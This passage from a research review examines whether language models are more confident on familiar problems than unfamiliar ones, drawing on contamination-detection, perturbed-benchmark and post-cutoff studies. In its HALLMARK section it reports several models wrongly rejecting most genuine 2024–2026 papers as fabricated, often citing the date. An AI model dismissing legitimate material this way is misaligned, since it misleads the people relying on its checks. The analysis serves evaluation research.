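The average token probability alone reached only 0.757. This lower figure is more relevant to whether familiarity raises confidence, because CoDeC measures a change in probability rather than its level. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, but some unseen text is just as easy to predict. Both figures are based on the probability of existing text, so neither measures a model's confidence in its own solutions.

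When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen, but rose only slightly on other question-answering tests. For OLMo 7B, an open model, CoDeC scores on the training datasets rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 477,000. By then the model had been trained on only a small part of its data, so its scores, too, must largely reflect familiarity with a kind of text rather than with particular items.

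If training on some problems raises a model's confidence on all problems of the same type, comparing seen and held-out questions from one test will show only part of the effect of familiarity. The model might be less confident on a problem of an unusual type than on either group.

CoDeC does not work on every model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored above 99% on every dataset, whether or not it could have seen the data. Its confidence in a text fell even when an identical copy came first. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to heavy training for chat and reasoning, after which the model predicts that a plain text will end and a dialogue or reasoning will begin. The probability such a model assigns to a plain text may therefore be a poor measure of how familiar the text is.

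### What changes in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and later work found that prior exposure to a problem is harder to detect in them. For one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the researchers fine-tuned such models on half the questions from six tests, together with worked solutions. Fine-tuning raised the token probability of the models' responses by a similar amount on the trained half and the held-out half. Most methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a question did little better than chance. The researchers suggest that the models had learned ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions, instead of memorising particular solutions.

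In their other main experiment, they fine-tuned an ordinary model on leaked solutions. This left a clear difference between seen and unseen questions, which a detector based on average token probability separated with an AUROC of 0.75. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers to problems from outside the tests, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. The contaminated model was still 5.0 percentage points more accurate than a clean one, down from 8.8 points before reinforcement learning.

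The mathematical analysis of this result comes unusually close to the familiarity gap, because it compares correct answers with correct answers. It defines the gap as

G = (average loss of correct answers to unseen questions) − (average loss of correct answers to seen questions),

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer. G is therefore a familiarity gap measured by token probability on a logarithmic scale. The researchers assume that it starts above zero and argue that reinforcement learning shrinks it through clipping, a rule that limits how strongly any one answer can change the model. When they removed clipping, the AUROC stayed at 0.73, as the argument predicts. But the detector averaged over eight responses to each question without selecting the correct ones, so the experiment did not measure G directly.

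Questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this stage rewards answers and does not train the model to reproduce a given text. It notes that exposure therefore does not leave the high token probabilities that older detectors rely on. Stated confidence or P(True) might still differ between seen and unseen questions. The positive results from PaCoST come from small models released in 2023 and may not carry over to current reasoning models.

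### Why higher confidence may be justified

None of these experiments alone shows a bias, because exposure raises accuracy as well as confidence. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, for example, performance on MATH improved sharply once the training data contained around 100 copies of the test set.

Results for the fine-tuned Llama model in PaCoST suggest how much more accurate a model can be on questions it was trained on. The model gave its chosen option a token probability close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried a detector based on the probability of the correct option, it therefore flagged a question roughly whenever the model answered correctly. It flagged 86% of the trained questions and 40% of the clean ones, which suggests that the model answered about those percentages correctly.

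Suppose a model with these accuracies always had a confidence of 0.9 in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. Its average confidence would be 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.83 on the trained questions and 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.60 on the clean ones. The difference of 0.23 would come entirely from the difference in accuracy, and the familiarity gap would be zero. The same could happen on a smaller scale between original questions and paraphrases. The t-test in PaCoST uses all answers, so a model that gets a few more questions right in the original wording can produce a significant result even if its confidence in right answers never changes.

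A better design compares matched models. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) randomly split each of two multiple-choice tests in half. They trained one version of a model on the half under study and another version on the other half, adding the same 110,000 unrelated examples to both. Both versions had practised the same kind of question, which removes most of the spillover that complicates comparisons with an untrained model. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the correct option. If the probability is 0.45 in the version that has not seen the question and 0.90 in the one that has, exposure has doubled it.

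They also tried to distinguish easy questions from hard ones the model has memorised, since both can get high confidence. They trained several copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. The larger the share of the probability that came from exposure, the more it tended to vary between copies. Confidence that depends on training order may therefore be a sign of memorisation, while confidence on easy questions should be more stable.

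However, the probability of the correct option also rises when exposure turns a wrong answer into a right one. One could therefore compare the two versions only on questions that both answer correctly. Higher confidence in the exposed version would then show that exposure raises confidence even when the answer stays the same. Some of that increase could still be justified, so one would also have to check each version's calibration on all its answers. Randomly inserting test questions during pretraining would extend the comparison to the first stage of training, when models get most of their data.

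## What happens to confidence when a known problem is altered?

Rewriting a known problem makes it less familiar to the same model. Models are often less confident that they can solve the rewritten problem, but many rewritten problems are also harder, and some no longer make sense. In the experiment closest to a direct test, confidence fell much less when the answer stayed right than when it became wrong.

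### What each kind of alteration should do

Some alterations change only the wording of a problem. In code, for example, renaming a variable doesn't change what the program does, and neither does swapping the two branches of an if-else statement and negating its condition. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) uses both changes. Others change the answer or the method. Adding one condition to a probability problem can make the original formula useless, even if the text looks almost the same.

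| Alteration | If confidence follows correctness | If confidence follows familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Stays the same, if the model is as likely to be right | Falls, even when the answer is still right |
| New method needed, similar wording | Falls if the model is more likely to be wrong | Stays high, even when the answer is wrong |

A change of numbers lies between these cases, because the remembered method still works but the remembered answer doesn't.

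Rewording a problem would lower a model's confidence only if that confidence depended on familiarity with the wording itself, since a paraphrase is still a close variant of the original. *MMBench-Live* (2026) identifies this dependence on wording as the assumption behind PaCoST. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies similar logic to accuracy. A model that memorised a question should do better on the original than on a paraphrase, while a model with the necessary skill should do equally well on both.

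Rewording a problem often lowers accuracy, so some loss of confidence may be justified. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key people or things instead of naming them. But GPT-4o, which had written the new versions, scored higher on the paraphrases (67.7%) than on the originals (58.8%). A model may be more accurate on questions written in its own style, whether or not they were in its training data.

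Confidence can stay stable when a prompt is reworded and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten measures of confidence across 11 models, rewording only the instructions around a question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". On a set of science questions, stated confidence typically varied by about 0.01 between instructions that led to equivalent answers, and P(True) by about 0.05. However, the same measures also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. Stated confidence differed by only 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones, and P(True) by 0.18 more.

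A confidence measure can do well on the usual tests even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on each question's difficulty, and it had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83.

### Tasks that models had called feasible

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue that models mistake remembering solutions for being able to reason. They told four models to write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that were difficult but "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". Each model then had to confirm that each task was feasible when prompted separately. This produced 34 tasks per field for each model.

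Kale and Nadadur then altered the tasks in three steps. First, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with others from the same field and adjusted the data to match. Google Translate then turned the instructions into German, Spanish or French. Finally, a program shifted the numbers by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order didn't matter. Each task had three altered versions, so each model received 408. For each version, the model had to give a brief solution or declare the task infeasible.

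The table gives the share of altered tasks that each model declared infeasible, which Kale and Nadadur call the MIRAGE score.

| Field | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Technology | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Engineering | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

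These are large reversals, since the models had accepted every original task. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' earlier confidence came from memorised data and solutions. They also argue that science and medicine have the highest scores because textbooks in these fields repeat standard terms and types of problem. But DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in technology, and Mistral Large scored lowest in medicine.

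Kale and Nadadur did not check any solutions, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models were wrong to reject the altered tasks. Rejecting the altered version was a mistake if the model could solve both versions, but if it could solve neither, the mistake was judging the original feasible. A yes-or-no judgement of feasibility is also weak evidence of how confident the model would be in a particular answer.

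It is also unclear which change mattered, because every altered task combined all three. For example, a model might reject a task because the instructions are in German and the data in English, even if the new terms and numbers cause no difficulty.

Some of the altered tasks may have been infeasible. For example, if a task gives three shares of a mixture as 50%, 30% and 20%, raising each by 15% makes them add up to 115%. Kale and Nadadur refined their method by checking a tenth of the tasks by hand, so the rest could still contain such errors. Faulty items can greatly distort results. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes repairs to questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. On the repaired items, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 63 to 28 percentage points.

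The design would also produce many reversals in a model with no memory of the tasks. Suppose a task is so close to the model's limit that the model calls it feasible half the time, at random. Even if the task passes the first checks, the model will still reject its altered versions half the time. The MIRAGE score would then be 0.5, higher than Claude's overall score. Kale and Nadadur made such reversals more likely by asking for tasks near the limit and keeping only those the model had accepted.

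The prompts may have contributed too. The prompt for checking an original task called it "a simple task" and required only a one-word verdict. The prompt for an altered task mentioned the model's boundaries and required a solution as well. Kale and Nadadur do not report testing the original tasks with the second prompt, which would have shown how much the prompt mattered.

A second score in the paper, SKEW, measures how often a model's judgements disagree within a set of four tasks, the original and its three altered versions. Errors in the reported values make the score hard to use. Claude's overall SKEW is 0.32, which is lower than its score in any of the four equally large fields (0.36 to 0.48). Mistral's SKEW in science is 0.34, but it should be at least 0.48 if the model rejected 96% of the altered science tasks.

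Kale and Nadadur show that models' judgements of feasibility are unstable. This does not establish that memory is the cause, because they did not measure whether the tasks, or similar ones, appeared in the models' training data.

Self-assessment can also change when memory of the problem cannot be involved. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, kept them unpublished, and added an irrelevant passage to one version of each. Across 38 models, the passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet the models on average rated those versions as easier. Repeated attempts also agreed about as often with the passage as without it, so this agreement did not reflect the loss of accuracy either. (Akimitsu switched off random sampling, which probably made agreement higher than usual.)

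### Factual questions in obscure wording

In *ObfusQAte*, Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025) measured both confidence and signs that models had seen the questions in training. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write three obscure versions of each of a set of short factual questions, mostly from the public quiz set TriviaQA. The first version replaces names with descriptions, so that the telephone becomes a means of conversing over long distances. The second adds plausible wrong answers, and the third also adds irrelevant detail. Seven annotators corrected the rewrites, and the final set has 1,024 questions, including the originals.

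The confidence measure was P(IK), the probability a model gives to "I know" when asked about a question. Unlike P(True), which concerns a particular answer, P(IK) concerns the model's chance of answering correctly. The table shows how much P(IK) fell in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, along with GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Version | Average length in tokens | Fall in P(IK) | GPT-4o's accuracy |
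|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12 | – | 68% |
| Descriptions for names | 42 | 28–32% | 46% |
| Plausible wrong answers | 62 | 42–46% | 26% |
| Irrelevant detail | 116 | Up to 51% | 30% |

Confidence fell as the wording became more obscure, as one would expect if it followed familiarity. But GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, by 32%, 62% and 56% in relative terms, which is at least as much as the small models' confidence fell. If the small models lost as much accuracy, and were calibrated on the plain questions, they would be overconfident on the obscure ones. Ghosh and colleagues did not publish the small models' accuracy or separate P(IK) by whether the model answered correctly.

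The rewording also changed the content of some of the obscure questions. In one example, the right answer is the novelist Anita Loos, but the longest version describes Loos as a contemporary of the author it asks about. A careful reader would rule her out, so lower confidence in that answer is reasonable.

Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the questions were in the models' training data using Min-K%++, a method that judges this from token probabilities. For Llama, its AUROC was 47–55% on the plain questions and 38–44% on the two most obscure versions. They conclude that the obscure versions are effectively new to the models. However, guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, so the test found no sign that the models had seen even the plain questions. The plain questions may still have been familiar, but this test can't show that confidence fell because the altered versions were less familiar.

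### Confidence when the answer stays right

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) come closest to making the comparison that the familiarity gap requires. They replaced everyday terms in yes-or-no questions about cause and effect with symbols, so that "smoking" and "cancer" became, for example, X₁ and X₂. They kept the probabilities in the question and the correct answer the same. They measured confidence by taking the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, scaling them to add up to 1, and using the larger one.

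They then separated questions that a model answered correctly both times from those it got wrong after the change. In all five models they examined, confidence on questions about the effects of an intervention fell two to five times as much in the second group as in the first. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average drop was 0.135 when the answer became wrong and 0.025 when it stayed right.

The drop of 0.025 resembles a familiarity gap, because it is measured between correct answers to the familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same question. It is small, and the model's accuracy on these questions also fell, from 64.0% to 55.4%, so some of the drop may be justified. Most of the loss of confidence was in answers that had become wrong, as it should be.

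This is only weak evidence that the familiarity gap is small in general. Guessing gets about 50% of yes-or-no questions right, so many of the correct answers may have been lucky. The symbols also removed familiar words, and the questions themselves may have appeared in the models' training data, so this test differs from one that uses new problems in ordinary language.

Some substitutions also made the questions unclear. One question gives the chance of an alarm ringing for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee raises that chance. The altered version still mentions people who "drink coffee", but asks about "X₂ coffee". The model's confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.547 and its answer became wrong. The lower confidence is hard to call a mistake, because the question had become unclear.

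### When the remembered method no longer works

The opposite danger is that a model treats an altered problem as the original. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MATH-Perturb* with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve annotators wrote two new versions of each problem, making as few edits as possible. In the simple version, the answer changes but the original method still works. In the hard version, the original method fails and the problem requires more difficult mathematics.

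| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The extra difficulty explains at least part of this, so Huang and colleagues read wrong solutions to problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They estimated from 20 errors that a remembered method or goal caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's.

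In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. For any three neighbours, only two of the six possible orders meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

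Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so their results don't show whether models are confident in such mistakes. Repeated attempts at two problems give a small hint about confidence. Claude solved the round-table problem in half of 20 attempts, and the remembered reasoning caused 30% of its errors, or about three attempts. On another problem, o1-mini was right 75% of the time and made the same memory-related mistake in the other attempts. If confidence is measured by agreement across attempts, it would have been higher for the right answer than for the remembered one in both cases. But the two problems were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens, and the models' stated confidence could differ.

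The simple versions give clearer evidence that one model relied on memory. MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32% to 7% on problems from MATH's training set, but rose from 5% to 8% on problems from its test set. If changing the numbers in the problems had only made them harder, accuracy should have fallen on both sets.

Newer models also lose accuracy on altered problems. *RIDE* (2025) reports that 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, lost an average of 22% of their original accuracy when researchers made mathematics problems harder by altering them. Changing the rules of arithmetic helps distinguish errors caused by recall from those caused by difficulty, because the standard answer is then recognisably wrong. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports that models often gave the standard answer anyway, even after seeing examples of the new rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter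 model's accuracy was 41% on problems with changed rules, compared with 75% on a test without them. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that some models still gave the expected answer to a word problem after researchers had deleted the question, which is a sign of recall.

These studies all measured accuracy. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded confidence on both original and altered mathematics or programming problems and separated right answers from wrong ones. So it is unknown whether a model that correctly solves an altered problem is less confident in that solution than in its solution to the original, or whether a model that misapplies the original method is overconfident.

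Huang and colleagues' problems could help answer both questions. o1-mini's accuracy implies that it solved at least 249 of the 279 problems in both the original and the simple version. Comparing its confidence in the two versions of each of these problems would show whether it is less confident in correct solutions when the numbers are new. It also got 60 of the hard versions wrong. Comparing its confidence in errors from a remembered method and in other errors would test for overconfidence. Agreement across different wordings would be a poor measure here, since *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that it also tends to fall as problems get harder.

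Researchers could control familiarity without retraining a model. Huang and colleagues placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the hard version. For large models, this corrected many errors but also introduced new ones, equal in number to 18–40% of the original errors. Recording confidence with and without the original in the prompt would show whether a recently seen solution makes a model more confident in a method that no longer works.

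## Does confidence drop for facts and events after the training cutoff?

Some models are less likely to accept claims about things from after their training cutoff, while others stay just as confident even though they are right less often. Confidence changes most when a model judges someone else's claim, and can stay almost the same when it rates its own answer. Researchers can compare material from before and after the cutoff without rewriting problems or training the model further. But stated cutoffs are unreliable, and older and newer material can differ in other ways, so each comparison needs its own control.

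### Multiple-choice questions about scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly in the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. CUSP's multiple-choice questions describe a research problem and a result, then ask which of four technical approaches will achieve that result by a given date. The questions leave out names that the original paper introduced, since these could give away the answer.

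Each model's cutoff divides the advances into those it could have read about in training and those it could not. Wu and colleagues published accuracy and calibration on both sides of the cutoff for three models, using a random subset of 500 advances and the models' stated confidence. They give the difference between average confidence and accuracy for each group, but not the average confidence. The last column of the table shows average confidence, calculated by adding that difference to the accuracy.

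| Model and cutoff | Advances | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, July 2024 | Before | 0.67 | +0.246 | 0.92 |
| | After | 0.57 | +0.332 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2025 | Before | 0.77 | −0.051 | 0.72 |
| | After | 0.72 | −0.008 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, August 2025 | Before | 0.85 | +0.003 | 0.85 |
| | After | 0.82 | −0.005 | 0.82 |

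The calculation works only if accuracy and calibration were measured on the same questions. They appear to have been, because both use the same 500 advances and the same split, with 119 before R1's cutoff and 381 after. The implied figures also fit R1's published average confidence of 0.912 on the whole collection.

R1's confidence hardly changed although its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, so it became more overconfident. Claude's confidence hardly changed either, but Claude had been slightly underconfident on the earlier advances, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely on the later ones. GPT-5.4's confidence fell about as much as its accuracy. None of the three was noticeably underconfident on the later advances.

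The fall in R1's accuracy may be partly chance. It is at most about twice its standard error, and R1's accuracy fell by only 3 points across the whole collection.

These averages cover all answers, whereas the familiarity gap concerns only right ones. GPT-5.4 is close to calibrated, so its gap can be estimated from its accuracy and Brier score. If a model with accuracy m is perfectly calibrated, its Brier score B equals m − E[S²], where S is its confidence. Its average confidence in right answers is E[S²]/m, as shown earlier, which equals 1 − B/m. GPT-5.4's Brier score was 0.114 before the cutoff and 0.133 after it, so its average confidence in right answers was about 1 − 0.114/0.85 = 0.87 before and 1 − 0.133/0.82 = 0.84 after.

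That is a familiarity gap of about 0.03, which we would expect from a calibrated model whose accuracy fell by 0.03. But GPT-5.4 has a calibration error of about 0.04, so each average could be off by up to 0.05, and the true gap could be zero or as large as 0.12.

R1 is too badly calibrated for this method, but its average confidence in right answers can't have dropped much after the cutoff. If R1 was at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, that average was at least 0.90 after the cutoff. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the drop was at most 0.10. R1's confidence scores also gave little information about which answers were right. Giving every answer 0.92 before the cutoff and 0.90 after it would have produced Brier scores of about 0.28 and 0.35, close to the published 0.279 and 0.353.

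Wu and colleagues also let the models search the web for answers to the same questions. On the advances after each model's cutoff, unrestricted search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.92 and its implied confidence from 0.82 to 0.93. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and its confidence from 0.71 to 0.81. R1's accuracy rose much more, from 0.57 to 0.76, but its confidence rose only from 0.90 to 0.93. Finding an answer online differs from having seen it in training, but R1's confidence seems to depend little on what it knows in either case.

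Search also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the earlier advances, from 0.85 to 0.97, so the model had not retained everything it could have read about. Many of the "familiar" advances may have been only slightly familiar, in which case the comparison understates the effect of knowing a subject well.

### A true advance that GPT-5.4 rejected

CUSP's yes-or-no questions come closer to testing whether a model will dismiss a correct result because it is new. One question asks whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. The finding appeared that month, four months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. GPT-5.4 answered no, citing the "novelty and narrowness of the claim" and the low base rate for such an exact finding by that date. It also wrongly answered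 yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief.

GPT-5.4's reasoning about the true claim was defensible. Most specific findings one could describe will not appear by a given date, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should usually predict that a finding won't. But this reasoning can't explain why the model accepted the altered claim, which was also quite specific.

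The rejection was not typical of GPT-5.4 either. Across the whole collection, it accepted 64% of the true advances and 60% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 27% and 30%, and GPT-4o accepted 19% and 23%. The last two models rejected most advances of both kinds and accepted the altered ones slightly more often than the true ones. This looks like a general tendency to reject claims rather than a response to novelty.

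Wu and colleagues found that average accuracy across the true and altered claims was close to 50% both before and after each model's cutoff, changing by at most 5 points. However, this average would not show whether a model became more reluctant to accept both kinds of claim after its cutoff. The models' confidence is also hard to interpret. In one published example, R1 answers "no" with a confidence of 0.35, which may be the probability it gives to "yes".

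Wu and colleagues tested whether people could distinguish the true claims from the altered ones in advance. They gave people the same search results as GPT-4o for 100 advances in AI, with information from after the model's cutoff removed. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They had to skip any advance they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

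### Forecasts of world events

A model needs no skill to "forecast" an event whose outcome it has read about, so the cutoff should matter much more here. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on more than 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 questions resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 after the latest.

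Li and colleagues mainly studied whether a model can forecast a past event as if it did not know the outcome. They told the models to use only information from before 2023. This instruction removed just 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions, even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned anything from 2023 or later.

The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Always giving a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the models did little better than that on events they could not have read about. The later questions were only slightly harder for people. Metaculus forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

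The timing of the change is further evidence that exposure caused it. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. In the last three months of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on the same questions. If the questions had become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time. General ability can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on events after both cutoffs.

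This is strong evidence that exposure improves forecasts, but it doesn't show what happened to confidence, because a Brier score combines confidence and accuracy. Take a forecaster who always has a confidence of 0.87 in the more likely outcome and is right 87% of the time. The Brier score is 0.87 × 0.13² + 0.13 × 0.87² = 0.11, the same as the models' average on the earlier questions. Two quite different changes could raise it to 0.24:

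| Change after the cutoff | Confidence | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls along with accuracy | 0.60 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Confidence stays the same | 0.87 | 70% | 0.24 |

The first forecaster is still calibrated, but the second has become overconfident. Li and colleagues report forecast errors rather than average confidence, so their results fit either description.

Confidence fell in a few of the reported examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, which happened. It gave 0.67 that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025, which did not happen. Because the first answer was right and about a familiar event, while the second was wrong and about a new one, the comparison can't show whether familiarity or correctness explains the drop.

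The effect also depends on the kind of event. When models were told to ignore recent knowledge, the difference in Brier score between earlier and later questions was still 0.111 for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business. Li and colleagues suggest that models retain heavily reported events, such as elections, more firmly. If so, two events from the same month can differ greatly in how familiar they are to a model.

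### Genuine papers that models call fake

The clearest cases of models rejecting something true because it is recent come from a test of academic references. Language models sometimes invent references, and some conferences now use automated checkers to find them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models can do this checking. The model is given a reference's details, such as its title, authors, venue and year, and decides whether the reference is genuine or fabricated.

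In the main test, almost all the genuine references are to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. An additional set has 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated references. The table shows how often four of the models called a genuine paper fake.

| Model | Mostly 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
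| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Eight of the twelve models rejected between 59.5% and 88.7% of the genuine newer papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 rejected too many as well, but less often. Only the two Claude models rejected newer papers about as rarely as older ones. (A later run of the main test gave both Claude models higher rates, of about 16%, so small differences between models mean little.)

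These are verdicts, not degrees of confidence, but we can treat an acceptance as a confidence of 1 and a rejection as 0. GPT-5.1 has a familiarity gap of 0.759 − 0.411 ≈ 0.35, while the gap is about zero for both Claude models.

GPT-5.1 rejected far more of the newer references than the share of fakes in this set justified. Two thirds of them were genuine, so accepting every reference would have given the right verdict 67% of the time. GPT-5.1 accepted only about 72 of the 300 genuine papers, so even if it had caught all 148 fabricated references, it would have been right just 49% of the time. However, GPT-5.1 had no information about how many references were fabricated, and a request to look for fakes may suggest that they are common. When Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of the request on 150 references, the share of genuine papers that a given model rejected varied by 10 to 37 percentage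 points.

Some of the disbelief comes from the date in the reference. Kim and colleagues also tested real biomedical papers from 2026, and every model rejected nearly all of them. In 89% of these mistaken rejections, the model's explanation cited the date as being in the future. A model that is wrong about the current date might reject a paper even if it knew the subject well. Reminding models of their training cutoff reduced mistaken rejections of recent papers, but mostly because the models then declined to give a verdict, which is the more accurate response when they cannot know whether a paper exists.

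The Claude models may have done so well on the papers from 2024 and 2025 because they are better at accepting papers they weren't trained on. They may also have been trained on these papers, since they have the latest cutoffs of the models in the main comparison. To distinguish the two explanations, Kim and colleagues used a recall probe, in which a model has to name a paper's authors from the title alone. A model that can do this was probably trained on the paper. If a model also accepts papers whose authors it can't name, memory is a less likely explanation.

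For Opus 4.7, the probe suggested good judgement rather than memory. However, a model might recognise a title without being able to list the authors, so a paper it fails to recall may still be familiar. If the model accepts such a paper, that is weak evidence that it accepts unfamiliar ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model from another company, performed close to Sonnet 4.6, so the pattern may not be specific to Anthropic's models. Kim and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not claim to have found the cause.

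### Sentences a model has read but may not remember

A text from before the cutoff can also be unfamiliar, even if it was certainly in the training data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) compared conclusions from medical abstracts that models had seen in training with conclusions from abstracts published after all seven models had finished training. Six of the models had trained on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes the older abstracts.

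Each model had to say whether a sentence describes a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. The abstracts do not contain these labels, so a model could have read the sentence without seeing the answer. Any extra confidence would be hard to justify, as it would be when Yax and colleagues trained a model to predict only the questions.

The models could barely do the task. Their accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 32.8%, and random guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on older and newer sentences differed significantly in only one of the seven models, Dolly-v2-12B (p = 0.001). However, the tests compared only the average accuracies for the four kinds of relationship, so they had little power and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

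Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities that a model gives to the four options:

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy ranges from 0, when one option gets all the probability, to ln 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four get the same. The four models without additional training to follow instructions had average entropies between 1.32 and 1.35, so they were almost as uncertain as possible.

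Entropy differed significantly between older and newer sentences in five of the seven models, by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. But one of the five was Qwen, the model that had not trained on The Pile, so the older and newer sentences may differ in some other way that affects uncertainty. The difference also went in the opposite direction in one of the five models, and the published results don't make clear whether the older or the newer sentences generally had lower entropy.

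The models may not have remembered the older sentences at all. When Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues asked models to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, those trained on The Pile chose the original 24.8% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier research they cite suggests a model needs to see a text about 100 times to memorise it reliably. So the study gives little evidence about the effects of real familiarity. Even a clear difference in entropy would be weak evidence about confidence in correct answers, because most correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

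### Judging a claim and trusting a solution

DeepSeek R1 was tested in both CUSP and HALLMARK. It had too much confidence in its own answers about new material and too little in other people's references to it. This difference may not be due to who made the claim, since the two tasks differ in several other ways. Still, R1's low confidence in references to recent papers would have been a poor predictor of its confidence in its own answers.

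Lower confidence is also easier to justify for later events than for new problems. A model can't establish by reasoning alone whether a particular paper exists or whether a country signed a treaty last month. Without that information, it should be unsure, even if the claim turns out to be true. But it can check each step of a proof using mathematics it learned before its cutoff, whatever the date of the problem, so lowering its confidence in the proof because the problem is new could be a mistake.

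CUSP's multiple-choice questions fall in between. Reasoning can show that an approach would probably work, but not that researchers actually used it. In the multiple-choice version of the opioid question, GPT-5.4 argued that drugs that activate the receptor only weakly were the most plausible strategy, but the researchers had succeeded with a different one. Low confidence in such an answer may reflect uncertainty about what other people did rather than doubt about the model's own reasoning. Contest problems from after the cutoff avoid this ambiguity because the model can work out and check the whole solution itself.

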